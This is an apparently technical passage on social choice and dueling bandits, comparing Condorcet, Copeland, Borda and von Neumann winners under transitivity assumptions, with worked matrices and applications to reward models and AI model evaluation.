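The argument also shows that if $i$ and $j$ tie under SST, they are clones. Each does at least as well as the other against every opponent, so their rows are identical. When no single option is on top, the top tier is a set of clones, and the Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners all come from it.

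Conversely, a matrix whose rows are ordered in this way satisfies SST. Suppose $i$ beats or ties $j$, and $j$ beats or ties $k$. Row $i$ is at least row $j$ in every entry, so $p_{ik} \geq p_{jk}$. Row $j$ is at least row $k$ in every entry, so $p_{ji} \geq p_{ki}$, which is the same as $p_{ik} \geq p_{ij}$. SST is therefore equivalent to assuming that whoever wins or ties a head-to-head comparison does at least as well as their opponent against everyone else.

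### How far SST can bend

Some dueling bandit algorithms accept a weaker version, relaxed stochastic transitivity. In a total order with $i$ above $j$ above $k$, it requires only that

$$\gamma\,(p_{ik} - \tfrac12) \geq \max(p_{ij} - \tfrac12,\; p_{jk} - \tfrac12)$$

for some constant $\gamma \geq 1$, and $\gamma = 1$ gives back SST. Any $\gamma$ above 1, however close, lets the Borda winner differ. If A beats B with probability 0.501 and C with probability 0.8, while B beats C with probability 0.81, then $\gamma = 1.04$ is enough, and B's Borda score is 0.6545 against A's 0.6505.

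A small violation can do only small damage, though. Against each option $k$ below it, a rival $i$ of the Condorcet winner $c$ gains at most $p_{ik} - p_{ck} \leq \tfrac12(1 - 1/\gamma)$, and it gains nothing against options between $c$ and itself. Its Borda lead over $c$ is therefore at most

$$\frac{K-2}{2(K-1)}\Big(1 - \frac1\gamma\Big),$$

or about 0.04 for ten options and $\gamma = 1.1$. As $\gamma$ grows, this rises to the limit for matrices with a Condorcet winner and no other structure.

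Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe Beat-the-Mean, an algorithm that works under relaxed transitivity. It scores each option by its win rate against randomly chosen opponents that are still in contention. This amounts to estimating a Borda score, although the algorithm is designed to find the best option in the total order. Its regret bound grows with the seventh power of $\gamma$. Compared with $\gamma = 1$, the bound about doubles at $\gamma = 1.1$ and is 128 times as large at $\gamma = 2$.

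Papers in this field often pair SST with the stochastic triangle inequality, $p_{ik} - \tfrac12 \leq (p_{ij} - \tfrac12) + (p_{jk} - \tfrac12)$, again for $i$ above $j$ above $k$. This inequality limits how large a margin may be and helps bound the number of comparisons an algorithm needs. It does not ensure that the Borda and Condorcet winners coincide, since the 51/49 example satisfies it.

*Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits* (2022) assumes that human judgments satisfy SST because dedicated assessors were very nearly transitive in earlier experiments. This is evidence against cycles, but SST also constrains the sizes of majorities. In the 51/49 example, every voter is transitive, yet the matrix fails SST. Jamieson and colleagues think the transitivity conditions behind the early algorithms often fail in practice.

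### Less is enough for the winner alone

SST orders all the rows. For the four definitions to name the same winner, it is enough that one row is on top. Call this the row condition: there is an option $c$ with

$$p_{ck} \geq p_{ik} \quad \text{for every option } i \text{ and every opponent } k.$$

Setting $k = i$ gives $p_{ci} \geq 1/2$, so $c$ is undefeated, and putting all the weight on it gives a von Neumann winner. Its Borda score is at least that of any other option. Because $c$ beats every option that $i$ beats, it also has the highest Copeland score. If $c$ ties with no other option, it is the Condorcet winner and the only winner under every definition.

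Researchers on dueling bandits call the strict form of this condition, with $>$ in place of $\geq$, the general identifiability assumption. In *Factored Bandits*, Zimmert and Seldin (2018) call the same idea uniform identifiability in a wider class of problems, where the best choice must outperform every alternative in every setting. SST with a Condorcet winner guarantees only the form with $\geq$, since it allows two options to do equally well against a third. The Borda winner is still unique because the Condorcet winner beats every other option head-to-head.

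In the zero-sum game that defines the von Neumann winner, a Condorcet winner is the best choice against an opponent who also plays well. An option $c$ that meets the row condition is at least as good as any other choice against every opponent, so it has the top Borda score. It also has the top average under any other weighting of the opponents, as long as the weights are the same for all options. No weaker condition guarantees this, because if $p_{ck} < p_{ik}$ for some $k$, a weighting that concentrates on $k$ gives $i$ a higher average than $c$.

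The row condition does not determine the order of the losers. If A beats B with probability 0.9 and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.55, A's row has the largest entry in every column and its Borda score is 0.75. C's score of 0.425 exceeds B's 0.325, even though B beats C. The condition also does not require a total order. The matrix in which A beats every member of a cycle satisfies it, since 0.9 is the largest entry in each loser's column.

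Several papers rely on assumptions close to the row condition. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) assumes a total order and, in one of its assumptions, requires strong transitivity and the triangle inequality only for triples that contain the best option. This implies the row condition, because a rival can beat $k$ only if $k$ is lower in the order, and then the best option does at least as well against $k$ as the rival does. The assumption is slightly stronger than the row condition, since it also requires that the best option's margins not shrink down the ranking.

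Reading the matrix by columns, Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, state the condition that the Condorcet winner is the strongest opponent of every other option. They consider this quite strong and note that it holds under SST but not for every total order. When it holds, comparing each rival directly with the Condorcet winner rules it out with the fewest comparisons, up to constants and logarithmic factors. When it doesn't, comparisons among the losers may be far more informative. In the 51/49 example, C's strongest opponent is B. Seven straight losses to B are enough to doubt that C is the Condorcet winner, since an evenly matched option has less than a 1% chance of such a run, whereas showing that C loses to A takes about 10,000 labels.

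### Scores behind the probabilities

A scalar-utility model assumes that each option has a score $s_i$ and that

$$p_{ij} = F(s_i - s_j)$$

for some increasing function $F$ with $F(-x) = 1 - F(x)$. The model arises when judges perceive each option's quality with an independent error and the errors have the same distribution for all options, unlike in the example of the erratic A. Normal errors give the model that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

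If $s_i \geq s_j$, then $s_i - s_k \geq s_j - s_k$ for every $k$, so $p_{ik} \geq p_{jk}$. The rows are ordered by score, which is SST. If a single option has the top score, the inequality is strict for its row, and Zimmert and Seldin use this to show that such models satisfy their identifiability condition. The option with the highest score therefore wins under all four definitions, even if $F$ is unknown.

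SST does not imply that such scores exist. The following matrix is a counterexample.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Option 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Option 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Option 4 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Every column decreases from top to bottom, so the rows are ordered and SST holds. Suppose scores existed. Option 1 beats option 2 more often (0.7) than option 3 beats option 4 (0.6), so the score gap between 1 and 2 would be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to both, the gap between 1 and 3 would be larger than the gap between 2 and 4. Option 1 would then beat option 3 at least as often as option 2 beats option 4, but in the table these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, so no such scores exist.

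Scalar utility adds to SST a single scale that accounts for all the probabilities. The winners do not depend on whether this scale exists. The four options have Borda scores of 0.817, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.183.

The Bradley–Terry model fixes the function $F$ as the logistic function:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p_{ij}}{p_{ji}} = e^{s_i - s_j}.$$

Under the model, the odds of winning multiply along a chain. In the first table of three responses, response 1 beats response 2 at odds of 2 to 1, and response 2 beats response 3 at the same odds. Response 1 must then beat response 3 at 4 to 1, which is the probability of 0.8 in the table. The table fits the model exactly, with scores of $\ln 4$, $\ln 2$ and 0.

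Zimmert and Seldin work with a different function, $F(x) = (1+x)/2$, under which margins are simply differences in score. Scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 give win probabilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.8. Bradley–Terry would require odds of $(0.65/0.35)^2 = 3.45$ for the last pair, or a probability of 0.775, so this is a scalar-utility matrix that is not a Bradley–Terry matrix. With this function the Borda score is a rescaled version of the underlying score,

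$$B_i = \frac12 + \frac{K}{2(K-1)}(s_i - \bar{s}),$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average score in the pool.

Agreement under Bradley–Terry is a special case of agreement under SST. The logistic function is increasing, so an option with a higher score has a higher probability of beating each opponent. SST therefore holds, and the four winners coincide. Bradley–Terry implies nothing more than SST about who wins, but it describes the whole matrix with only $K-1$ score differences, which means nine numbers for ten options instead of 45. These results assume that the matrix follows the model and may not hold when the model is fitted to a matrix that doesn't.

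### Why mixed populations break the assumptions

The assumptions are often plausible for one person but wrong for a population. Each voter in the 51/49 example has a consistent ranking, and the 0/1 matrix of a single consistent ranking satisfies SST. The average of the two groups' matrices violates SST because the groups order the rows differently and neither order holds in the average.

With more groups, WST can fail as well. If a third of the people rank the options A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Two groups of unequal size with fixed rankings cannot produce such a cycle, because every majority is then the larger group's preference. If the judgments are noisy, however, two groups are enough, even when each one follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly:

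| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 (60% of people) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 (40% of people) | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the pooled matrix, A beats B with probability 0.528, B beats C with probability 0.559, and C beats A with probability 0.559. These preferences form a cycle, so the population fails even the weakest condition on order, although the strongest assumption holds within each group.

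The cycle appears because pooling averages probabilities rather than scores. Group 2 prefers B to A by 10 points, but a win probability cannot exceed 1, so this preference counts for at most 40% of the judgments. Group 1 prefers A to B less strongly, but it chooses A 88% of the time, which is enough to outweigh group 2. On the other two pairs, group 1 is closer to indifferent, so group 2's preferences decide the result.

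If every group has the same order and satisfies SST, the pooled matrix also satisfies SST, because $p_{ik} \geq p_{jk}$ holds in each group for the same pairs $i$ and $j$ and therefore holds for the average. For example, if everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same order, but some people are decisive and others nearly indifferent, the pooled matrix satisfies SST even though it generally does not follow a Bradley–Terry model. Similarly, an option that meets the row condition in every group meets it in the pooled matrix, however the groups rank the other options.

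### Sufficient, not necessary

The four winners often agree even when these assumptions fail. If a Condorcet winner exists, its direct margins may happen to outweigh what its rivals gain against the other options.

Suppose the win probabilities for three options are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and we keep only the matrices that have a Condorcet winner, which we call A. All of these matrices satisfy WST, two thirds satisfy MST, half satisfy the row condition and one third satisfy SST. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the amounts by which $p_{AB}$, $p_{AC}$ and $p_{BC}$ exceed 1/2. B has a higher Borda score than A when $z > 2x + y$, which has probability 1/24, and by symmetry C outscores A with the same probability. The Borda and Condorcet winners therefore agree in 11 out of 12 matrices, including seven eighths of those that violate SST. Win probabilities from human judgments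 are not uniformly distributed, so these fractions don't predict how often the winners agree in practice.

In the table, "yes" means that the Condorcet winner, if one exists, must also win under that column's definition. The last column gives a matrix that satisfies the assumption but not the next one. The row condition comes last because it is not part of the sequence. SST implies it for finite pools, but WST and MST do not, and it implies neither WST nor MST.

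| Assumption | Does a Condorcet winner exist? | Copeland | Von Neumann | Borda | Satisfies this but not the next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner exists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always | A above a cycle of B, C and D |
| WST | Unless top options tie | Yes | Yes | Not always | $p_{12} = p_{23} = 2/3$, $p_{13} = 0.51$ |
| MST | Unless top options tie | Yes | Yes | Not always | The 51/49 example |
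| SST | Unless top options tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | The four-option matrix above |
| Scalar utility | Unless top options tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | $p_{12} = p_{23} = 0.65$, $p_{13} = 0.8$ |
| Bradley–Terry | Unless top options tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Row condition | Unless top options tie | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

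## When no option beats every other

Pooled judgments can form a cycle, as they did for the two groups that each followed a Bradley–Terry model. If the best options in a pool form a cycle, the pool has no Condorcet winner. The Copeland, Borda and von Neumann winners still exist, but they can differ with only three options, and with six they can have no option in common.

### A cycle of three options

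Suppose option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.9, option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.6, and option 3 beats option 1 with probability 0.55.

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | Copeland score | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.675 | 0.18 |
| Option 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| Option 3 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.73 |

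Each option beats one other, so all three are Copeland winners. Option 1 is the Borda winner because its big win over option 2 outweighs its narrow loss to option 3. The von Neumann winner puts nearly three quarters of its weight on option 3, whose Borda score is below 1/2.

These weights follow from the fact that a von Neumann winner is a lottery that ties exactly with each option in its support. Let $g_j = \sum_i w_i m_{ij}$ be the lottery's weighted margin against option $j$. The von Neumann condition requires every $g_j$ to be at least 0. The average $\sum_j w_j g_j$ is the lottery's margin against itself, which is 0 because $m_{ij}$ and $m_{ji}$ cancel. Since no $g_j$ is negative, the average can be 0 only if $g_j = 0$ for every option with positive weight.

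In a cycle of three, all three options must be in the support. A lottery with all its weight on one option would need that option to be undefeated, and a lottery over two options can't tie with both, since one of them beats the other. The lottery therefore ties with all three options, which gives

$$w_3 m_{31} = w_2 m_{12}, \qquad w_1 m_{12} = w_3 m_{23}, \qquad w_2 m_{23} = w_1 m_{31},$$

and the solution is

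$$w_1 : w_2 : w_3 = m_{23} : m_{31} : m_{12}.$$

Each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the margins are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. Dividing by their sum of 1.1 gives weights of 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73.

Option 3 gets most of the weight because option 2 loses to option 1 by 0.8, and option 3, the only option that beats option 1, does so by just 0.1. To tie with option 1, the lottery needs eight times as much weight on option 3 as on option 2. It still has to include option 2, because nothing else beats option 3.

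The weights are therefore a poor guide to quality. Someone who had to choose a single option and wanted its worst result to be as good as possible would choose option 1, whose lowest win rate is 45% (against option 3), compared with 40% for option 3 (against option 2).

If the opponent is equally likely to be any of the three options, option 1, the Borda winner, wins about 62% of the time, and the lottery, the von Neumann winner, wins exactly 50%. Against its strongest opponent, option 1 wins 45% of the time, while the lottery still wins 50%. In this example, choosing the lottery over option 1 lowers the average win rate by about 12 percentage points and raises the worst-case win rate by 5.

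### Four options

With four options and no ties, there are four possible lists of Copeland scores. In two of them, 3-2-1-0 and 3-1-1-1, there is a Condorcet winner, which gets all the weight. If the scores are 2-2-2-0, three options form a cycle and each of them beats the fourth. The von Neumann winner must tie with every option it includes, so the fourth gets no weight. The weight rule then divides the probability among the three Copeland winners.

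Only one pattern of pairwise results gives the scores 2-2-1-1, apart from relabeling the options. A beats B and C, B beats C and D, C beats D, and D beats A. The Copeland winners are A and B.

A always gets positive weight. If it had none, any weight on C or D would make the lottery lose to B, which beats both, so all the weight would have to go to B. But B loses to A. The von Neumann support therefore always includes at least one of the two Copeland winners.

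It can leave out B. The weight rule for the cycle of A, C and D gives weights proportional to $m_{CD}$, $m_{DA}$ and $m_{AC}$. This lottery beats B, and B gets no weight, if

$$m_{AB}\,m_{CD} > m_{AC}\,m_{BD} + m_{DA}\,m_{BC}.$$

For example, let A beat B with probability 0.9, let C beat D with probability 0.9, and let the other four victories have probability 0.6. The left side of the inequality is then 0.64 and the right side is 0.08, so the von Neumann winner gives 2/3 to A and 1/6 each to C and D. It beats B 73% of the time. If the inequality is reversed, the von Neumann winner mixes A, B and D instead. If the two sides are equal, the lottery on each cycle is a von Neumann winner, and so is every mixture of the two, and all of them include A.

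With four options, the Borda winner can have no weight in the von Neumann winner. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.65 and C with probability 0.505, D beats A with probability 0.505, B always beats C and D, and C always beats D. B has the highest Borda score, 0.783 against A's 0.55, and ties A for the top Copeland score. The von Neumann winner puts 98% of its weight on A, about 1% each on C and D, and none on B.

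### Five options, then six

With five options, the von Neumann winner can exclude every Copeland winner. Dudík and colleagues give this example, written here in margins:

| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 | against 5 | Copeland score | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.95 | 2 | 0.444 | 1/3 |
| Option 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.538 | 1/3 |
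| Option 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.538 | 1/3 |
| Option 4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Option 5 | 0.95 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.431 | 0 |

Option 4 is the only Copeland winner and the Borda winner. (Dudík and colleagues report its Borda score as 0.54 because they include each option's comparison with itself.)

Adding the first three rows column by column and dividing by 3 gives 0 against each of options 1 to 3, $0.1/3 = 0.033$ against option 4, and $0.05/3 = 0.017$ against option 5. None of these is negative, so the uniform lottery over options 1 to 3 is a von Neumann winner. It is the only one, because a lottery with weight on option 4 or 5 would lose to it, and the weight rule allows only equal weights on a cycle whose margins are all 0.5.

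Option 4 scores high because it narrowly beats options 2 and 3 and comfortably beats option 5, but it loses to option 1 three times in four. Option 1 looks weak on average because it almost always loses to option 5, but in the lottery options 2 and 3 make up for that loss.

In the paper's example, the Copeland and Borda winners are still the same option, but adding a sixth option, which is not in the paper, separates them. Option 6 has a margin of −0.04 against each of options 1 to 4 and +1 against option 5, so it wins 48% of its comparisons with each of the first four and all of its comparisons with option 5.

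| | Options it beats | Copeland score | Sum of margins | Borda score | Von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 3 | −0.41 | 0.459 | 1/3 |
| Option 2 | 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.534 | 1/3 |
| Option 3 | 1, 5, 6 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.534 | 1/3 |
| Option 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.544 | 0 |
| Option 5 | 1 | 1 | −1.55 | 0.345 | 0 |
| Option 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.584 | 0 |

The sums of margins add up to 0 and the Copeland scores to 15, the number of pairs, as they should. Each option's Borda score is 1/2 plus a tenth of its sum of margins. The Copeland winner is now option 4. The Borda winner is option 6, although it loses to four of its five rivals. The von Neumann winner is still uniform on options 1 to 3, because each of them beats option 6 by 0.04.

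The von Neumann winner is a lottery that no option beats, so adding an option changes it only if the new option beats the lottery. The lottery also remains a von Neumann winner if we remove an option outside its support. Removing option 5 from the six-option pool changes the Borda winner from option 6 to option 1 and makes options 1 and 4 tie for the highest Copeland score, but the von Neumann winner stays the same.

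### Why the support has an odd number of options

Every support so far has had one or three options. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Brandl, 2016) proves that a unique von Neumann winner always has an odd number of options in its support. The proof depends on the rank of a margin table, the number of independent equations it contains.

Let the support have $s$ options. The lottery ties with each of them, so its weights solve $s$ linear equations. Brandl also proves that a unique von Neumann winner strictly beats every option outside its support, so it still beats them after a small enough change to the weights inside the support. If the equations had a second independent solution, adding a small multiple of it to the weights and rescaling would give another von Neumann winner. Since the winner is unique, every solution is a multiple of its weights, so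 the $s \times s$ table of margins between supported options has rank $s-1$.

A skew-symmetric table, meaning one with $m_{ij} = -m_{ji}$, always has even rank. This is because its rank equals the number of nonzero eigenvalues, which are imaginary and come in pairs, $i\lambda$ and $-i\lambda$. So $s-1$ is even and $s$ is odd.

A variant of rock-paper-scissors shows the effect. It adds a well, which beats rock and scissors because both fall in, and loses to paper because paper covers it. The best strategy plays paper, scissors and well a third of the time each and never plays rock. Rock never does better than the well against any move, and a unique best strategy could not use all four moves.

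Even-sized supports can occur when there are several von Neumann winners, as when two options tie at the top. Such ties are rare in large samples. Brandl and Brandt (2026) note in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that the winner is always unique if an odd number of voters each rank all the options.

Brandl also shows that if the margins are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, every set with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the support, with probability $2^{-(K-1)}$. With three options, the probability of a Condorcet winner is three quarters. With ten options, it is only 10/512, about 2%, and the most common support size is five, with probability 252/512. Measured preferences are much less cyclic than random margins, so these figures do not predict how large supports are in practice.

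### The game on majority directions

In the margin game, a majority of 90% counts for more than one of 55%. In a simpler game, the payoff is +1 if the chosen option beats the opponent's and −1 if it loses. This game suits two parties that each pick a platform and care only about winning the election. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton studied it in 1993 and named the support of its optimal strategy the bipartisan set. According to Brandl and Brandt, Kreweras's original lottery also used majority directions, while Fishburn's uses the margins.

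Without ties, the game on directions always has exactly one optimal strategy. Suppose it had two, and let $S$ be the set of $s$ options that at least one of them uses. Both strategies would tie with every option in $S$, since neither can beat a mixture of the two. The equations for $S$ would then have two independent solutions, so the table for $S$ would have rank at most $s-2$. But a skew-symmetric table of even size whose off-diagonal entries are all odd has an odd determinant. This is because the determinant adds or subtracts one product of odd numbers for each rearrangement that leaves no item in its place, and the number of these rearrangements is odd when the size is even (1 for two items, 9 for four, 265 for six). An odd determinant cannot be 0, so the table for $S$, after removing one option if $s$ is odd, has rank at least $s-1$, which rules out a second strategy. The same argument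 proves the result for an odd number of voters, because the difference between votes for and against is then odd for every pair.

The two games can have different supports even in small pools.

| Example | Winner of the game on margins | Winner of the game on directions |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle of three | 0.18, 0.09 and 0.73 on options 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 on each option |
| Four options, with victories of 0.9 and 0.6 | 2/3 on A, 1/6 on C, 1/6 on D | 1/3 each on A, B and D |
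| Five options | 1/3 each on 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 each on 1, 3 and 4 |
| Six options | 1/3 each on 1, 2 and 3 | 1/3 each on 1, 3 and 4 |

In the last three examples, the bipartisan set contains a Copeland winner that the margin game excludes. In the five-option matrix, option 4 has three victories, two of them narrow, but narrow victories count as much as wide ones in the game on directions.

The lottery from the game on directions can lose most of its individual comparisons with a particular option. In the cycle of three, a uniform draw wins only 38% of its comparisons with option 1. In the five-option matrix, the lottery over options 1, 3 and 4 loses to option 3 in 55% of comparisons. The margin game therefore gives the right guarantee when a single user drawn at random makes each comparison, while the game on directions gives the right one when a majority vote settles each contest.

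Weights in the game on directions can also be very uneven. For example, we can replace one member of a three-option cycle with another three-option cycle, and repeat this inside each new cycle. Each cycle divides its share of the probability equally among its three members, so the options in the $k$th and innermost cycle get $1/3^k$ each. *Computing Possible and Necessary Equilibrium Actions (and Bipartisan Set Winners)* (2021) derives weights of this form. With seven options, three of them get only 1/27 each, so knowing that an option is in the bipartisan set tells us little about how often the lottery would choose it.

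*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses "bipartisan set" for the support of the margin game, which Brandl and Brandt call the essential set. Voting theorists have also defined other sets of winners from the direction of each pairwise majority, including the top cycle, the uncovered set and the Banks set, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues list as targets for dueling bandits. *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint* (2023) reports that those two sets may have no option in common.

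### The case for the von Neumann winner over Copeland

Zoghi and colleagues chose the Copeland winner because it is "a natural, conceptually simple extension of the Condorcet winner". It is a single option that anyone can find by counting pairwise wins. They also prove that when no two options tie head to head, at most $2d+1$ options can lose to $d$ or fewer rivals. So if a Copeland winner loses only once, there are at most three Copeland winners.

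Dudík and colleagues consider the von Neumann winner a more natural extension of the Condorcet winner than the Copeland winner is. Their main reason is that a Copeland winner can lose to an option that isn't one, as option 4 loses to option 1, while no option beats a von Neumann winner. This guarantee matters when a Copeland winner's victories are narrow and its defeat is large, a case the Copeland score doesn't distinguish from large victories and a narrow defeat. They also object that adding clones can change the Copeland winner.

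Another argument for von Neumann winners is what Brandl and Brandt call population-consistency. If the same lottery is a von Neumann winner in each of two groups, it is also one in the pooled population, because each pooled margin is an average of the two groups' margins. Brandl and Brandt prove, under mild technical conditions, that maximal lotteries are the only rule that combines this property with composition-consistency, which governs how a rule treats groups of similar options. They also prove that no rule without randomisation can satisfy population-consistency and remain unaffected by cloning.

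The von Neumann winner and Borda's rule are both population-consistent, but only the von Neumann winner always agrees with the Condorcet winner when there is one. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) therefore presents maximal lotteries (von Neumann winners) as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. The 1978 theorem that no rule can have both properties applies only to rules that return options, so it doesn't rule out the von Neumann winner, which is a distribution over options.

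The resolution helps only when both groups have the same lottery. Suppose one group has the preferences of the three-option cycle, and a second group of equal size has the same preferences with options 2 and 3 swapped. Each group's lottery gives option 1 a weight of 0.18. In the pooled population, option 1 beats each of the others with probability 0.675, so it is the Condorcet winner and the pooled lottery gives it a weight of 1. This does not violate population-consistency, because the two groups had different lotteries, but neither lottery gave any sign of the pooled result. Borda picks option 1 in both groups and in the pool.

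The same example shows that the game on directions is not population-consistent. It gives both groups the uniform lottery, but when the groups are pooled, it gives all the weight to option 1. Brandl and Brandt mention another variant, which cubes every margin before solving the game and is composition-consistent but not population-consistent. Population-consistency is therefore a reason to use the margins themselves rather than some other function of them.

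Another way to compare the rules is by people's welfare. Suppose each annotator gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and compares responses by a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness $\eta$, where a larger $\eta$ means fewer errors. A rule's worst-case ratio is the highest average utility that any choice could achieve divided by the average utility that the rule achieves, in the worst case consistent with the matrix. Halpern and colleagues survey results by Gölz and colleagues showing that, if each annotator makes only one comparison and $\eta$ is large, this ratio is at least about $\eta/2$ for every rule, and the von Neumann winner reaches this limit. The Borda winner's ratio is at least about $\eta$ and at most of order $\eta^2$. These results favour the von Neumann winner over the Borda winner, at least in the worst case, but do not settle the choice between the von Neumann and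 Copeland winners.

### Objections to randomising

The guarantee holds only before the draw. In the cycle of three, whichever option the lottery draws, another option beats it. The most likely result, option 3, loses 60% of its comparisons with option 2. A person who receives one response gets no benefit from the others the lottery might have drawn.

Halpern and colleagues answer that any fixed choice must break the cycle somewhere, whereas the lottery preserves the disagreement. Maura-Rivero and colleagues likewise see an advantage for training language models, because a maximal lottery returns a distribution when people disagree about a few options. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* adds that randomising prevents some of the strategic manipulation that affects deterministic voting rules. The 2023 paper recommends the method for comparing AI agents, where a single winner is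 not always needed.

The von Neumann winner, a random draw among the options, is most convincing when the cycle reflects a real difference in taste and the choice is repeated for many users. It is less convincing for a question with one correct answer. In that case, a cycle suggests that annotators judged different pairs by different criteria, and a random draw doesn't correct their judgments.

Another objection is that an option can lose weight by improving. If option 1 in the cycle of three beats option 2 every time instead of 90% of the time, the margins become 1, 0.2 and 0.1, and the weights become 0.15, 0.08 and 0.77. Option 1's weight falls from 0.18 to 0.15 because the lottery must now include more of option 3 to offset option 2's heavier defeat. If a company divided its traffic among models according to these weights, the developer of option 1 would lose traffic by improving its model.

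The weights can also jump after a small change in the population. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* gives an example with three models and two groups of users. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. The results are the same among Spanish speakers, except that model 3 beats model 1. All the margins are 0.6. If 49% of users speak English, model 3 beats model 1 by 0.012 overall, and the weights are 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. If 51% do, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and its weight is 1. Its Borda score barely changes, from 0.647 to 0.653. Copeland is just as sensitive as the weights here, changing from a three-way tie to a single winner.

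Even a stable lottery can serve some groups badly, because the margins are averages over everyone. The same paper calculates the maximal lottery for votes on LMArena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models, and finds that all the weight goes to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which does noticeably worse among users of some languages. The paper proposes robust lotteries instead, which maximise the worst margin over a set of plausible matrices, such as one for each language. On the LMArena data, the robust lottery spreads the weight over four models and raises the lowest win rate among the language groups. However, its guaranteed win rate may fall below 50%, because the matrices can favour different options, and there may be no lottery that wins at least half the time against every option in all of them.

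## What a fitted reward model picks, and how the candidate pool changes it

A preference matrix covers only the options in the candidate pool. In the 51/49 example, A beats B and C narrowly, while B beats C every time and is the Borda winner. If we delete C, only the comparison between A and B is left, so A now has the higher Borda score, 0.51 against 0.49, even though preferences between A and B haven't changed.

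The other three definitions agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner, and they still pick A. A Condorcet winner beats every rival, so removing some rivals doesn't change the winner, and a new option can displace it only by beating or tying it.

Language model developers rarely compute any of the four winners. They fit a reward model, which gives each response a single score, and train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. When annotators' preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, the scores usually rank responses in Borda order, so the highest-scoring response also depends on which other responses were in the pool.

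### Copies of an option

Weak options are not the only ones that can move the result. Suppose the pool contains $a$ copies of A, $b$ copies of B and $c$ copies of C, and that copies tie with one another. If each A and each B meets every other member of the pool once, the expected wins of an A minus those of a B are

$$0.01\,(a+b) - 0.49\,c .$$

Each extra copy of A or B in the pool helps A a little, because A does slightly better than B against either. Each extra copy of C helps B 49 times as much. So A has the higher Borda score only if C makes up less than 2% of the pool.

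Dudík and colleagues cite this sensitivity to copies as one argument against the Borda and Copeland winners. They consider it especially serious in their setting, where the options are decision rules from a very large class that may contain many identical rules.

For Copeland, suppose three options form a cycle, where 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, and all three beat each of $L$ weaker options. Now suppose we add a copy of option 1.

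| | Victories before | Victories after |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $L+1$ | $L+1$ |
| Copy of option 1 | – | $L+1$ |
| Option 2 | $L+1$ | $L+1$ |
| Option 3 | $L+1$ | $L+2$ |

All three were Copeland winners, and now option 3 is the only one, because it beats both copies of option 1. Copying option 2 would have made option 1 the only winner, and copying option 3 would have done the same for option 2. Someone who wanted option 3 to win could submit option 1 again. If the three victories in the cycle have equal margins, copying option 1 also makes option 3 the only Borda winner.

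The von Neumann winner doesn't have this weakness. Let $w$ be a von Neumann winner, and replace option $a$ with several clones $a_1, \ldots, a_r$. Divide the weight $w_a$ among the clones in any way and leave the other weights alone. Against an option $j$ that is not one of the clones, the clones together contribute

$$\sum_{s} w_{a_s} m_{a_s j} = m_{aj} \sum_s w_{a_s} = w_a m_{aj},$$

which is what $a$ contributed before, so the weighted margin against $j$ is unchanged. Against a clone $a_t$, the other clones contribute 0 because they tie with it, just as $a$ contributed 0 against itself, and every remaining option has the same margin as before. All the weighted margins are therefore still at least 0, and the new distribution is a von Neumann winner.

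Conversely, by the same equations, adding up the clones' weights in a von Neumann winner of the larger pool gives a von Neumann winner of the original pool. If the original winner was unique, the clones' total weight is fixed, but it can be divided among them in any way. In the cycle with equal margins, option 1 and its copy share a weight of one third, and options 2 and 3 get one third each.

### Near-copies in sampled responses

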